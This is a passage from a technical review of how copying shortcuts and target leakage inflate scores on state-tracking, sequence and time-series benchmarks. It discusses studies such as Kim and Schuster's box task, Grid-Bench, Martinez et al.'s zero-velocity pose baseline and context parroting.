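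Without the hidden errors, this mistake would not matter for a model that sees the inputs and the starting value, because its ceiling would be 100% in both modes. With the hidden errors, the ceiling also depends on sequence length. For free-running addition, it averages 62.1% over 20 positions and 21.9% over 128, so a figure from short sequences is too high for long ones. If a test occasionally reveals the true total, the ceiling *k* positions after the last reveal is 0.1 + 0.9 × (17/18)ᵏ. The model, the shortcut and the ceiling are comparable only if all three are based on the same information at the same positions.

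### High averages and plateaus

Averaging over positions that need no computation can also make a model look better than it is. When the previous target is visible in the noisy task, adding and copying give the same answer at the 80% of positions where the input is 0. At the remaining 20%, adding is right 95% of the time and copying 0.6% of the time. If a model adds at a fraction *f* of those positions and copies at the rest, its overall accuracy is 76.1% + 18.9% × *f*. An accuracy of 85% sounds close to the ceiling of 95%, but it corresponds to adding at only 47% of the positions where adding matters. (Teacher forcing has a similar effect in a path-finding task discussed later, where it makes most tokens easy.)

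Ozelim and Zenil's tests had many such positions. As examples accumulate, they rule out programs, and in 63% of the scored combinations of task and number of examples, only one candidate answer was left. Every predictor gets a perfect score there, even the worst possible one. On the raw scale, where 1 is a perfect match to the exact reference, a reference that picks each next symbol at random still scored about 0.85. Ozelim and Zenil therefore rescaled the results so that the worst predictor gets 0, the random-symbol reference gets ½ and the exact reference gets 1. On this scale, 45 of the 46 model configurations whose output probabilities they could read fell below ½, although models answered up to 92% of queries correctly.

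An average can even hide a failure completely. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for transformers that copy bit strings, under assumptions that cover most common position encodings. If a model confidently copies some string at every length, then at large enough lengths it miscopies another string that differs from the first in one bit. The changed bit has so little influence on the output that the model writes the first string again. Only one bit is wrong, so token accuracy approaches 100% as the string grows, although exact match would score the copy as wrong. The theorem itself concerns average log-loss, which approaches the loss on the correctly copied string.

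If a model's accuracy on the noisy task levels off at 76% during training, it may not have learned about three quarters of the task, because shifted copy reaches the same score without any addition. The plateau doesn't prove that the model copies, since a model that adds but makes random mistakes could also level off there. But it isn't evidence of partial mastery until someone rules out copying.

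Bendi-Ouis and colleagues plot each architecture's accuracy on six tasks in "cognitive radar" charts and treat a larger area as greater cognitive ability. Partial scores therefore count as degrees of ability, which is valid only if the accuracy on each task is above what a shortcut can reach. The charts also use the best result from 150 training runs per task and difficulty, which favours architectures whose results vary a lot between runs.

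Zuhri and colleagues count a task as solved when accuracy reaches 0.9, which avoids grading partial scores. But a fixed threshold needs to lie between the shortcut baseline and the ceiling. If targets are visible and fewer than 10% of positions have updates, shifted copy would pass 0.9 on token accuracy. On the free-running noisy total, a perfect adder would pass 0.9 only at the first two positions. The running total used by Zuhri and colleagues avoids both problems because it has few zeros and no hidden errors.

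### When the model sees the current target

A shifted copy uses an earlier answer, but in *leakage of the current target*, the model receives the answer being scored. A wrong shift can cause this. For example, at position 8 of the strip, the model should receive the 7 from position 7 and predict a 2, but if someone shifts the target row by one column too few, it receives the 2. Leakage can also happen when a transformer is missing its causal mask, which prevents each position from using later ones.

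On the noisy task, a model that copies the current target scores 100%, above the 95% ceiling for a model that sees only the previous target and the input. With 100 sequences of 20 positions, the standard error at the ceiling is about 0.5 percentage points, so a score above 96.5% is hard to explain by luck. On the task without hidden errors, the ceiling is already 100%, so the leak can't be detected from the score. This is a good reason to include unpredictable noise in at least one version of a benchmark.

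A model can score below the ceiling even when answers leak. A model that reads the answer at one position in ten and adds correctly elsewhere would score 95.5%, only one standard error above the ceiling, and a weaker model with the same leak might score well below it. Scores can also exceed the ceiling without leakage, for example if the dataset was filtered and the calculated ceiling no longer holds.

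*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) documents a leak in the paper's first version, which proposed a memory design for language models. That version tested the design by hiding a short code in a long text and asking the model for it at the end. It reported that the design improved exact match by 23 and 20 percentage points at two depths in texts of 2,048 tokens. However, the program compared each answer token with the model's output one position too late, after the model had already read that token. Both the training loss and the score used this alignment, so the model could succeed by repeating the token it had just read.

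To confirm the fault, Swamynathan trained a model on texts in which the characters of the answer never appeared before the answer itself. The model could not retrieve the answer from earlier text, so it could beat chance only if it had access to the answer it was predicting. Token accuracy reached 100% within 100 training steps with the original alignment but stayed at chance with the correct one.

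The earlier results had contained other signs of error. Accuracy was 11% at 1,024 tokens, 80% at 2,048 (the length used in training) and 0% at 4,096, although finding a code should be easiest in the shortest text. One plot also showed a "random" line at 25%, left over from an older test with four choices, so even the chance level was wrong. After correcting this and several other faults, Swamynathan found no exact matches in any of the 2,250 paired trials and retracted the main claims.

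The same control works on most synthetic tasks. Researchers build data on which the ceiling is known to be at chance, then check whether the model still scores above it. For text, where the exact ceiling is unknown, they shuffle the data instead. *Kan Extension Transformers* (2026) recommends shuffling the target tokens within a batch and training briefly. If the model has access to the true next token, its perplexity still falls towards 1, the value for a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1. *When to Ponder* (2026) reports that a method that updates a model while it reads passed a similar check. The method reduced the loss by 14.9% on normal text but by only 0.8% on shuffled text, where there was little left to learn.

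Leaks can also come from parts of a model unrelated to the mask. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. With a method called expert choice, later tokens can affect where the router sends earlier ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) found the leak through an abnormal drop in loss of about 10%, which became smaller when the researchers shuffled tokens in the selection step. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) measures such leakage as the fewest bits of extra information that a router without access to later tokens would need to make the same choices.

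A more direct check is to change the last token of a sequence and see whether any earlier output changes. In a correct model, none does. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, planted 192 leaks in eight public models. Inspecting the attention masks found none of them, while the changed-token test found them all and identified the layer where each began. The test also found a real leak in the PyTorch code that two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, run when optional GPU software is missing. The leak appeared only in sequences longer than one chunk (256 tokens for Zamba2 and 128 for Nemotron-H). Kim and colleagues' first survey of models used 48-token sequences, which are too short to show it. They measured changes in the models' outputs, not how much the leak would raise a benchmark score.

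The changed-token test would not have detected the alignment error in Swamynathan's program, because the error was in the scoring and would have occurred even with a correct model. To detect such an error, a researcher can change one target in the model's input and check whether the prediction scored against it changes. If it does, the model's input for that prediction included the answer.

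## How much apparent state tracking can copying explain?

In many language-model tests of state tracking, the prompt gives a starting state and a list of changes, and the model answers questions about the final state. The starting state is the only one the model can copy, as in the test by Hou and colleagues. Copying it gives the right answer for every object that ends up as it began, and a test with many objects and few changes has many such objects.

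### Seven beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models keep a record of the situation a text describes. One of the datasets they used, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix their contents. They ran the text through two language models, BART and T5, and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal representation of a beaker's opening description to predict what the beaker holds after the latest instruction. The probe predicted the full contents correctly for 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5.

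Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, looked at which beakers the probe got right. In one example, the first beaker holds 1 unit of green liquid, the second 2 units of red and the third 3 units of red. The instructions are to pour the last red beaker into the first and mix, which leaves 4 units of brown in the first, the original 2 of red in the second and nothing in the third. Only the first beaker requires a model to combine the starting state with the instructions. The model can get the second right by repeating the opening description, and the third just by recognizing that the liquid has gone.

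Across the whole dataset, the beakers divide as follows:

| Final state | Share of beakers |
| --- | --- |
| Same as the initial state | 62.7% |
| Empty, but not at the start | 24.9% |
| Anything else | 12.4% |

The probe was right on 86.8% of the first two groups combined and on 3.1% of the last group.

At 3.1% accuracy, the last group adds only 0.4 percentage points to the total score. The probe beat copying by about 13 points, so nearly all of that margin came from beakers that had become empty. A rule that repeats the opening description unless an instruction empties the beaker could score up to 87.6%, well above the probe. (It might score less in practice, because an instruction can drain a stated amount, and the rule would then need to know how much was left.)

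Li and colleagues include the copying baseline in their results table as "no change", with the same 62.7%. In the text, however, they compare copying with the probe on whole states, where all seven beakers have to be right. The probe scored 7.6% with BART and 14.3% with T5, while copying scored zero, because one changed beaker makes the whole copied state wrong. This comparison makes copying seem like a minor problem, but it doesn't rule out the combined rule, which gets the whole state right as long as the instructions have only emptied beakers.

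Their tests on other networks are better evidence that the representations contain more than the opening text. A probe on a randomly initialised network scored 64.9%, and one on a network without general pretraining scored 62.8%, both close to the accuracy of copying. Pretraining therefore added information about what had changed. Judging by Kim and Schuster's figures, most of that information was about whether a beaker was empty.

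Two further experiments had related problems. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, the probe scored 96.9% with T5. But many facts never vary between games (the chest of drawers is always in the bedroom), and Kim and Schuster found that always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%, a shortcut that relies on frequency rather than copying. In the other experiment, Li and colleagues transplanted a beaker's representation from one text to another, and the model's next instructions changed accordingly. The representation always came from a text in which the beaker had just been drained, so this experiment also tested only emptiness.

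Kim and Schuster left open whether the problem lay in the data or the models, rather than concluding that language models can't track state. They built a new test to find out which.

### Seven boxes

In the new test, seven boxes contain everyday objects, up to three in each. Each of twelve operations then puts objects into a box, removes them or moves them to another box. For example, if Box 1 starts with a book and Box 2 with an apple, and the book then moves to Box 2, the model must answer that Box 2 contains the apple and the book. The model answers a question about every box before the first operation and after each one, which makes 91 questions per scenario. An answer counts only if it names every object in the box and no others. Kim and Schuster left out any operation that empties a box regardless of its contents, because it would let a model ignore everything before it.

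A model that only copies the initial state can still answer many of these questions. If each operation touched one of the seven boxes at random, a given box would remain untouched after five operations with probability (6/7)⁵, or about 46%. The model would then get at least 46% of the questions right. The real figure depends on the mix of operations, because a move touches two boxes. If all five were moves, about 19% of the boxes would be untouched.

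For this reason, Kim and Schuster sort the questions by how many operations affected the box and by whether its final contents match its initial contents, rather than reporting a single average. A box can be affected by several operations and still end with its initial contents, for example when an object is put in and then taken out. Copying the opening description scores 100% when the contents match and zero when they don't, so a model that copies is easy to recognise.

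They also compared the models with a random baseline that outputs zero to three objects from the clauses that mention the box. This baseline is much harder to beat than a random choice from all the objects in the text. The comparison shows whether a model does more than list objects that appear near the right box number, but it doesn't measure copying.

Each model received two worked examples before the test. Flan-T5, in versions with 250 million and 3 billion parameters, behaved almost exactly as if it were copying the initial state. Its accuracy was consistently high on boxes whose contents matched that state and close to zero on the others. GPT-3 also mostly repeated the opening description, but the operations sharply reduced its accuracy even where repeating was correct. Unlike Flan-T5 and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 consistently beat the random baseline on changed boxes. After seven operations on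 the same box, it still gave the complete contents in more than 25% of cases. GPT-4 did considerably better, though its accuracy also fell as operations accumulated.

Two other versions make it harder to copy the answer from the operations. In one, an instruction to move the contents of Box 2 may not name them. In the other, an instruction may mention "the guitar" when there are two guitars, and the model has to work out which one was in the box. GPT-3.5 still beat the random baseline on both, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations grew.

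Fine-tuning on the box task gave a very different result for T5, the model behind Li and colleagues' best probe score. The fine-tuned model answered almost perfectly on new starting states. When the training examples had at most two operations, it still got more than 45% right on longer sequences. A T5 with random initial weights and the same training mostly answered that the box was empty, which is another shortcut. So a model of this size can learn the task, but it doesn't learn it from every set of initial weights.

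### Untouched boxes and the effect of code

Kim and Schuster suspected that the GPT-3.5 models succeeded because they had trained on large amounts of program code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this on open models by comparing each with a version that had received extra training. It used the same box task and reported results on questions about untouched boxes separately, because a model can answer those questions by copying.

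FLoat is a version of Llama 7B with extra training on arithmetic, and earlier work had credited it with better state tracking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both models.

| Questions | Llama 7B | FLoat 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched boxes | 97.9 | 89.3 |
| Boxes with at least one operation | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| All | 28.7 | 27.6 |

Llama's overall average is slightly higher than FLoat's because Llama is better at copying. FLoat scores slightly higher on the questions that require tracking, but neither model beats the random baseline on them.

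Llama's average of 28.7% is only possible if about 26% of the questions were easy ones about untouched boxes, and FLoat's figures imply the same share. A rule that ignores every operation would therefore score at least 26%, within three points of both models.

Training on code helped on boxes with at least one operation. Code Llama beat Llama 2 consistently at 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder beat DeepSeek. At 7 billion parameters, Code Llama's advantage was small and came mostly from boxes with no operations or one. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 64.9% on boxes with at least one operation. Copying can't account for that score, since Llama 7B copied almost perfectly and got only 4.3% on the same kind of question.

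### Stories and shell games

All of those models are now old, and some researchers think the box task made tracking look harder than it is. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves objects between containers. In one version, models and people chose between two continuations, only one of which took the object from the right place. People were right 79.3% of the time, and Pythia, a family of open models, reached that level at 410 million parameters. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were close to perfect even on the most complicated stories.

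To control for two other shortcuts, Drożdż and Heilbron varied how recently the story had mentioned the object and replaced ordinary objects with invented words or implausible items such as a volcano. The replacements changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go in which containers.

But the controls don't cover copying the last stated location. These stories ask where an object is, whereas the box task asks what a box contains. In every question-and-answer story that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is the last container in the sentence that last mentions the object. Finding that container is a legitimate way to answer, but it only requires looking up one sentence. Some of the printed two-way choices are even easier, because the wrong continuation names a container that the story never mentions. Without a score for these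 two rules, it is hard to say how much tracking the 410-million-parameter model did. (Even on the box task, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models collect the relevant facts when the question arrives and do not update the boxes step by step.)

Easy items can inflate scores on video as well. In a shell game, a ball is under one of several cups that then change places. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, examined 189 shell-game clips from the Perception Test, a public benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set, but in many clips the cups were transparent or looked different, so a single frame could reveal the answer. Accuracy was 36.45% on the 107 clips left after filtering. On the 65 of these with three cups and at least one swap, it was 30.77%, slightly below the 33% expected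 from guessing.

If a clip has no swaps, copying the ball's starting position gives the right answer. Liu and Lee tested this with generated videos in which all the cups look the same, so models could not rely on recognising a distinctive cup. Most models were almost perfect with no swaps, but their accuracy dropped sharply after just one. The Gemini-3 models were an exception and made mistakes even on clips without swaps. They often identified the starting cup correctly but then described swaps that had not happened.

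### Copying a whole grid

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) allows a much closer comparison with copying, because models have to return a complete state and researchers can check every part of it. Six language models each received a grid of numbers, a set of rules and a list of events, all as text, and had to return the final grid in a single response, without tools. The grids have two, three or four dimensions and contain 252 or 256 cells.

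The benchmark has eight families of operations. Some act on a region that the instruction specifies, for example by reflecting the contents of a box or recolouring cells within a certain distance of a point. Others depend on the current state of the grid, such as growing a connected patch by one layer or sliding pieces until they meet an obstacle. Instructions that set a single cell appear between these operations and can change what later ones do. The histories contain 0, 1, 8, 16, 32 or 64 events, and the main test has 192 instances at each length.

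Copying explains none of the exact-match scores, because the initial grid is not the right answer on any of the 960 main instances with at least one event. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, got 183 of 192 grids completely correct after one event, 87 after 16 and 25 after 64. Claude 5 Sonnet got 137, 61 and 14. The other four models each got between 69 and 150 correct after one event, but none got more than one correct after 64.

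Xu and colleagues also tried a rule that starts from the initial grid and carries out all the single-cell instructions, but only the main operations in the second half of the history. On histories of 64 events, it got three of 192 grids right. A model therefore can't do well on exact match by following only the recent events.

Exact match, however, counts a nearly correct grid as wrong. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 got 33 grids right and MiniMax M2.5 got 31, but on the 84 grids where both returned a valid but wrong answer, Kimi typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax 67. The number of wrong cells also varied within one model. At 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all 24 grids with sliding pieces and all 24 with growing or shrinking patches, but the median number of wrong cells was 9.5 for sliding pieces and 103 for growing or shrinking patches.

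Cell accuracy reveals these differences, but a model can also raise its score by copying the initial grid. The table compares the percentage of cells that each model got right with the percentage that are already correct in the initial grid. Both figures cover only instances where the model returned a valid grid. The last column shows how many of the valid answers at 64 events were more accurate than the initial grid.

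| Model | 16 events: model | 16 events: copy | 64 events: model | 64 events: copy | Better than copy at 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 63.0 | 81.6 | 51.0 | 180 of 191 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 96.8 | 63.5 | 90.5 | 49.5 | 57 of 58 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82.4 | 63.3 | 56.1 | 50.6 | 98 of 151 |
| GLM-5 | 80.9 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 102 of 148 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.6 | 62.9 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 86 of 138 |
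| MiniMax M2.5 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 64 of 137 |

At 16 events, copying the initial grid would give both models about 63%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.0% and MiniMax scored 64.3%. Of the distance from copying to a perfect grid, GPT-5.6 Sol covered 95% and MiniMax 5%. Copying can therefore account for almost all of MiniMax's average, while GPT-5.6 Sol must have worked out most of the changes. At 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely got a whole grid right but still scored 31 points above copying. MiniMax scored 1.5 points above copying, and fewer than half of its valid answers were better than the initial grid.

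The figures for Claude 5 Sonnet at 64 events need more caution, because it returned a valid grid for only 58 of the 192 instances. If invalid answers scored zero, Claude's cell accuracy would be about 27%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On those 58 instances, a grid of zeros would get 56.5% of the cells right, seven points more than copying the initial grid. Claude's valid answers are still far more accurate than either baseline.

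Xu and colleagues also scored changed and unchanged cells separately. A cell counts as unchanged if its final value equals its initial value, even if it changed in between. A copy of the initial grid gets every unchanged cell right and every changed cell wrong. At 16 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 95.3% of changed cells and 99.0% of unchanged cells right. At 64 events, those figures fell to 73.6% and 88.7%. All six models were less accurate on changed cells than on unchanged ones at 16, 32 and 64 events.

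This split also shows that MiniMax was not simply returning the initial grid, although its average accuracy was almost the same as a copy's. At 64 events, it got 30.1% of the changed cells and 73.2% of the unchanged cells right, compared with 0% and 100% for a copy. Some of the changed cells may have been right by accident. Models list only the nonzero cells and any cell they omit counts as zero, so a model that omits a changed cell gets it right if its final value is zero. About half of the cells in the final grids are zero.

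## How well does repeating the last value predict simulated and measured systems?

The *persistence forecast*, the continuous counterpart of shifted copy, predicts that the next value will equal the previous one. For temperatures, joint angles and simulated positions, it is more useful to measure how far apart the two values are than to check whether they are equal.

### The error of a persistence forecast

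Take a stationary series, whose mean, variance *σ*² and correlations between values a fixed distance apart stay the same over time. Let *r* be the correlation between neighbouring values. The means cancel when one value is subtracted from the other, so the expected squared error of persistence is

E[(*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁)²] = *σ*² + *σ*² − 2*rσ*² = 2*σ*²(1 − *r*)

Researchers often report *explained variance*, or *R*², which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the target. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast that always gives the mean scores 0. For persistence,

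*R*² = 1 − 2(1 − *r*) = 2*r* − 1

Repeating the last value explains 90% of the variance when the correlation between consecutive values, *r*, is 0.95. At *r* = 0.5, it is no better than predicting the mean, and at *r* = 0 its R² is −1. For predictions more than one step ahead, *r* is the correlation at that lag.

If every target is 0 or 1, a wrong copy has a squared error of 1 and a right one has 0, so the average squared error of shifted copy is one minus its accuracy. Its accuracy can still be much higher than the share of variance it explains. On the electricity labels that Žliobaitė examined, shifted copy is 85% accurate but explains only about 38% of the variance.

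The best linear forecast from the last value alone keeps a fraction *r* of that value's deviation from the mean, and has an *R*² of *r*². At *r* = 0.95 it is barely better than persistence (0.9025 against 0.90), but at *r* = 0.5 its *R*² is 0.25 and that of persistence is 0. When persistence does badly, this forecast is a fairer baseline for judging a model.

On a series with *r* = 0.95, a model with an *R*² of 0.91 has only 10% less error than persistence, while a model with an *R*² of 0.96 has 60% less, even though the two scores are close.

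The *R*² of persistence also depends on whether the variance is calculated within each series or across all of them. Suppose every test series has a variance of 1 around its own mean and *r* = 0.5, so persistence scores 0 on each. If the series means have a variance of 9 and all the series are pooled before calculating *R*², the mean squared error is still 1 but the total variance is 10. Persistence then scores 0.90, only because the last value reflects the mean of its series.

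### Why shorter time steps raise the score

Sampling a smooth system more often brings neighbouring values closer together, while the overall variance stays the same. For a sine wave with *n* evenly spaced samples per cycle, *r* is cos(2π/*n*). Persistence scores 0.62 with 10 samples per cycle, 0.90 with 20 and 0.975 with 40. Each halving of the step divides the error by about four, because the change between samples is roughly proportional to the step and the error squares it. (For a quantity that random noise keeps pushing about, the squared error usually shrinks only in proportion to the step.)

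*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The paper is about models that predict the effect of an action when something hidden, such as a current pushing a boat, also affects the outcome. After the boat has taken one heading, the model must predict where another heading would have led in the same current.

One baseline in the paper, *factual copying*, answers with the outcome that actually occurred, as if the heading made no difference. This differs from persistence, which would answer with the boat's position before it moved, but the same argument covers both. Over a short step of duration *h*, each outcome typically lies within a distance proportional to *h* of the starting position. The two outcomes are therefore also that close to each other, and the squared error of either rule is at most proportional to *h*². The variance of the positions does not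 shrink with *h*, so both rules have

*R*² = 1 − O(*h*²)

where O(*h*²) stands for an amount that shrinks at least as fast as *h*². A benchmark with very short steps would give either rule a nearly perfect score.

*Counterfactual World Models* accepts a test condition only if factual copying, which reuses the observed outcome as the prediction for a different action, and the best possible prediction made without seeing the outcome each explain less than 60% of the variance. On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), factual copying explained between 6.7% and 43.5%. The proposed method takes the observed outcome and adds the difference that a trained model predicts between the two actions. It explained 85.6% to 95.7%, so copying alone cannot account for its results.

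The paper also shows that some systems cannot meet both limits at any noise level. One is a running sum, in which each step adds an action and a random disturbance to the previous total. Earlier disturbances stay in the total and add to its variance. If the current disturbance is large enough that prediction is hard without the outcome, this leftover variance makes factual copying score well. A system that keeps returning towards a resting point does not have this problem, and the paper gives an example in which both rules score exactly 50%.

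### Holding the last pose

*On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* (Martinez, Black and Romero, 2017) reports that persistence, which here means holding the last observed pose, beat the leading published models of the time. Martinez and colleagues call this baseline "zero-velocity". The task is to predict how a person will move over the next 400 milliseconds from recordings of their joint angles. The recordings come from the Human3.6M dataset, in which seven actors perform 15 activities.

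The table gives the average error in joint angles for two activities. ERD, LSTM-3LR and SRNN are the earlier recurrent networks, and the last row shows the network that Martinez and colleagues developed in response.

| Method | Walking, 80 ms | Walking, 400 ms | Smoking, 80 ms | Smoking, 400 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERD | 0.93 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 2.42 |
| LSTM-3LR | 0.77 | 1.47 | 1.34 | 2.16 |
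| SRNN | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 2.08 |
| Last pose held | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| New network | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.15 |

Holding the pose also beat all three older networks on eating and discussion, the other two activities in this comparison. Each figure is an average over only eight test sequences, but at 80 milliseconds the older networks had roughly twice the baseline's error or more on every activity. ERD's and LSTM-3LR's developers had not released their code, so the comparison used the SRNN researchers' versions.

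The older networks went wrong at the first predicted frame, which jumped away from the last observed pose. This was partly because the developers had added increasing noise to the true poses during training. The noise was meant to prepare the networks for their own mistakes when predicting from their earlier outputs, but it made the first predictions worse.

Martinez and colleagues made two changes. They trained their network on its own predictions instead of noisy true poses, and they had it output a change that is added to the previous pose. A network of this kind gives the persistence forecast whenever it outputs zero, so it starts from the baseline and only has to learn corrections. For walking at 80 milliseconds, the version without this second change had an error of 0.92, and the version with it had 0.34. (The first version also trained on longer predictions, so the whole difference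 may not come from the added connection.)

Even the final network did not always beat holding the last pose. It was worse on smoking at all four horizons and no better on discussion. Averaged over all 15 activities, its error was 0.36 at 80 milliseconds, against 0.42 for holding the pose, and 1.15 against 1.20 at 400 milliseconds. A person who is smoking or talking may hardly move for half a second, which would leave a model little room to improve on the held pose.

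### Copying the last block

For long forecasts, *Historical Inertia* (Cui, Xie and Zheng, 2021) uses a slightly different rule, which predicts the next 168 hours by copying the most recent 168 hours in order. The lag equals the forecast length, so the rule can pick up daily or weekly cycles that the ordinary persistence forecast misses.

On ETTh2, a dataset of hourly measurements from electricity transformers, the best published model had a squared error of 3.242 when predicting seven variables 168 hours ahead. Copying the last block, which needs no training, had an error of 0.572, or 82% lower.

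The choice of lag explains where the rule fails. ETTm1 contains similar measurements taken every 15 minutes, so a day is 96 steps. The table compares the squared error of the copied block with those of Informer, which was then a leading model for long forecasts, and a plain two-layer network that Cui and colleagues trained themselves.

| Forecast length | Informer | Last block copied | Plain network |
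| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 steps (6 hours) | 0.323 | 1.395 | 0.227 |
| 48 steps (12 hours) | 0.494 | 1.668 | 0.298 |
| 96 steps (1 day) | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.335 |
| 288 steps (3 days) | 1.056 | 0.526 | 0.360 |
| 672 steps (7 days) | 1.192 | 0.655 | 0.438 |

With a 12-hour forecast, copying predicts the afternoon from the night before, and its error is more than three times Informer's. With a 24-hour forecast, copying predicts each value from the same time on the previous day, and its error is lower than Informer's although the forecast is twice as long. The persistence formula predicts this pattern. For a pure daily sine wave, *r* is 0 at a lag of six hours, −1 at 12 hours and 1 at 24 hours, so the squared error would be 2*σ*², 4*σ*² and zero, respectively.

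Electricity consumption seems to have a weekly cycle as well. On an hourly dataset of 321 customers, copying had its lowest errors at forecast lengths of one week (0.212) and two weeks (0.247). The error was higher at 48 hours (0.328), even though that forecast is shorter.

These series can be predicted better than by copying, since the plain network had a lower squared error than the copied block in 19 of the 20 comparisons that involved predicting several variables. The results also show that Informer and its competitors, which researchers had compared mainly with one another, missed regularities that a very simple rule could use. The results were more mixed for predicting a single variable, and on ETTh2 Informer beat copying at nearly every forecast length.

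### Copying a matching stretch

A copying rule can also choose its lag separately for each forecast. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) studied such a rule in *Context parroting*. It finds the earlier stretch of a series most similar to the last few values, then copies what followed it. If the series so far is 2, 5, 9, 4, 7, 2, 5 and the rule compares two values at a time, the final 2, 5 matches the opening 2, 5. The forecast is therefore 9, 4, 7, 2, 5, repeated for as long as necessary.

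Zhang and Gilpin took the idea from the behaviour of Chronos, a *time-series foundation model*. Such models train on large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Chronos forecast chaotic systems surprisingly well, and its forecasts were often copies of earlier stretches of the input.

One comparison tested the copying rule against Chronos and five other models on 135 simulated chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so long forecasts eventually fail. Each model received 512 values and predicted the next 300. The copying rule had the lowest forecast error and used about a millionth of the computation Chronos did.

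The copying rule also did best on a measure of long-run behaviour, which compares how often the real and predicted systems visit each range of values. This is surprising because the rule always ends up repeating a loop, while a chaotic system never repeats exactly. But a long enough loop can have nearly the right statistics, so measuring long-run statistics instead of point-by-point error does not rule out copying.

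Results on measured data were less one-sided. On recordings from 28 coupled electronic circuits, the rule had an average absolute error of 0.083 over 50 steps, against 0.111 for Chronos, the next best. On heart recordings, its error was 0.624, against 0.684 for the foundation model Moirai. But Moirai had a lower squared error on the heart recordings, and it was slightly better on both measures on a simulated turbulent flow. Errors also varied widely between test cases, so the smaller differences are weak evidence of which method is better.

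The rule improves as the series gets longer, because a longer history contains closer matches. For a deterministic system, Zhang and Gilpin derive that the error one step ahead falls in proportion to

*L*^(−1/*d*)

where *L* is the length of the history and *d* is the fractal dimension of the set of states that the system visits. If *d* is 2, four times as much history halves the error. With unlimited history, the rule would predict the next value perfectly without containing any equation for the system. A benchmark that gives models more context therefore also raises its shortcut baseline, and a researcher has to recalculate the baseline for every context length.

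Chronos beat the copying rule when histories were short, so it must do something besides copying. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it continues local trends, which doesn't require finding a match. The rule also assumes that the system keeps behaving as before, so it fails when the series drifts.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) uses sine waves to show that copying can help or hurt predictions. On a perfectly regular wave, copying helped Chronos beat Chronos-Bolt, a related model that copies less. A second wave grew and then shrank. Because its last oscillations were small like its first ones, Chronos predicted that they would grow again, but they kept shrinking. Chronos-Bolt relied on the recent values and did much better. Chronos did not make this mistake on a wave that only shrank, since it had no earlier growing section to copy.

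Copying is a legitimate way to forecast and resembles methods that researchers in nonlinear dynamics have used since the 1980s. It becomes a shortcut when someone takes the forecasts as evidence that a model has learned the laws of the system. Zhang and Gilpin argue that a model that cannot beat copying has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. But beating copying doesn't show that a model has learned the physics, since it could do so by averaging several matches or by continuing a trend.

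### A series that defeats persistence

On some synthetic series, repeating the last value works badly and simple memory is the more serious rival explanation. NARMA-10 is a common test for *reservoir networks*, recurrent networks with fixed random connections in which training adjusts only a linear readout. The generator draws an input *u* between 0 and 0.5 at each step, with all values equally likely, and calculates

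*y*ₜ₊₁ = 0.3*y*ₜ + 0.05*y*ₜ(*y*ₜ + *y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *y*ₜ₋₉) + 1.5*u*ₜ*u*ₜ₋₉ + 0.1

A linear approximation of this recurrence gives a correlation of about 0.6 between neighbouring targets, so repeating the last value explains only about a fifth of the variance. In the usual version of the test, the network receives the inputs but not the earlier targets, so it has no previous target to copy.

A network could still do well by storing the inputs and leaving the rest to the readout. To find out whether a reservoir does more than remember, researchers compare it with a *delay line*, which stores the most recent inputs unchanged and has the same kind of linear readout. A delay line cannot multiply two inputs, and the series contains the product of the current input and the one nine steps earlier. It can get surprisingly close, however. Write each input as its mean, 0.25, plus a deviation *d*. Then

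*u*ₜ*u*ₜ₋₉ = 0.0625 + 0.25(*d*ₜ + *d*ₜ₋₉) + *d*ₜ*d*ₜ₋₉

A linear readout can reproduce every term except the last, which is uncorrelated with every stored input. The variance of *d* is 1/48, so the middle term has a variance of 1/384 and the last term 1/2304. The delay line therefore captures 6/7 (86%) of the product's variance without multiplying inputs together, leaving an error of √(1/7), or 0.38 standard deviations. The error for the complete series should be similar, because the rest of the recurrence mostly smooths the product over time.

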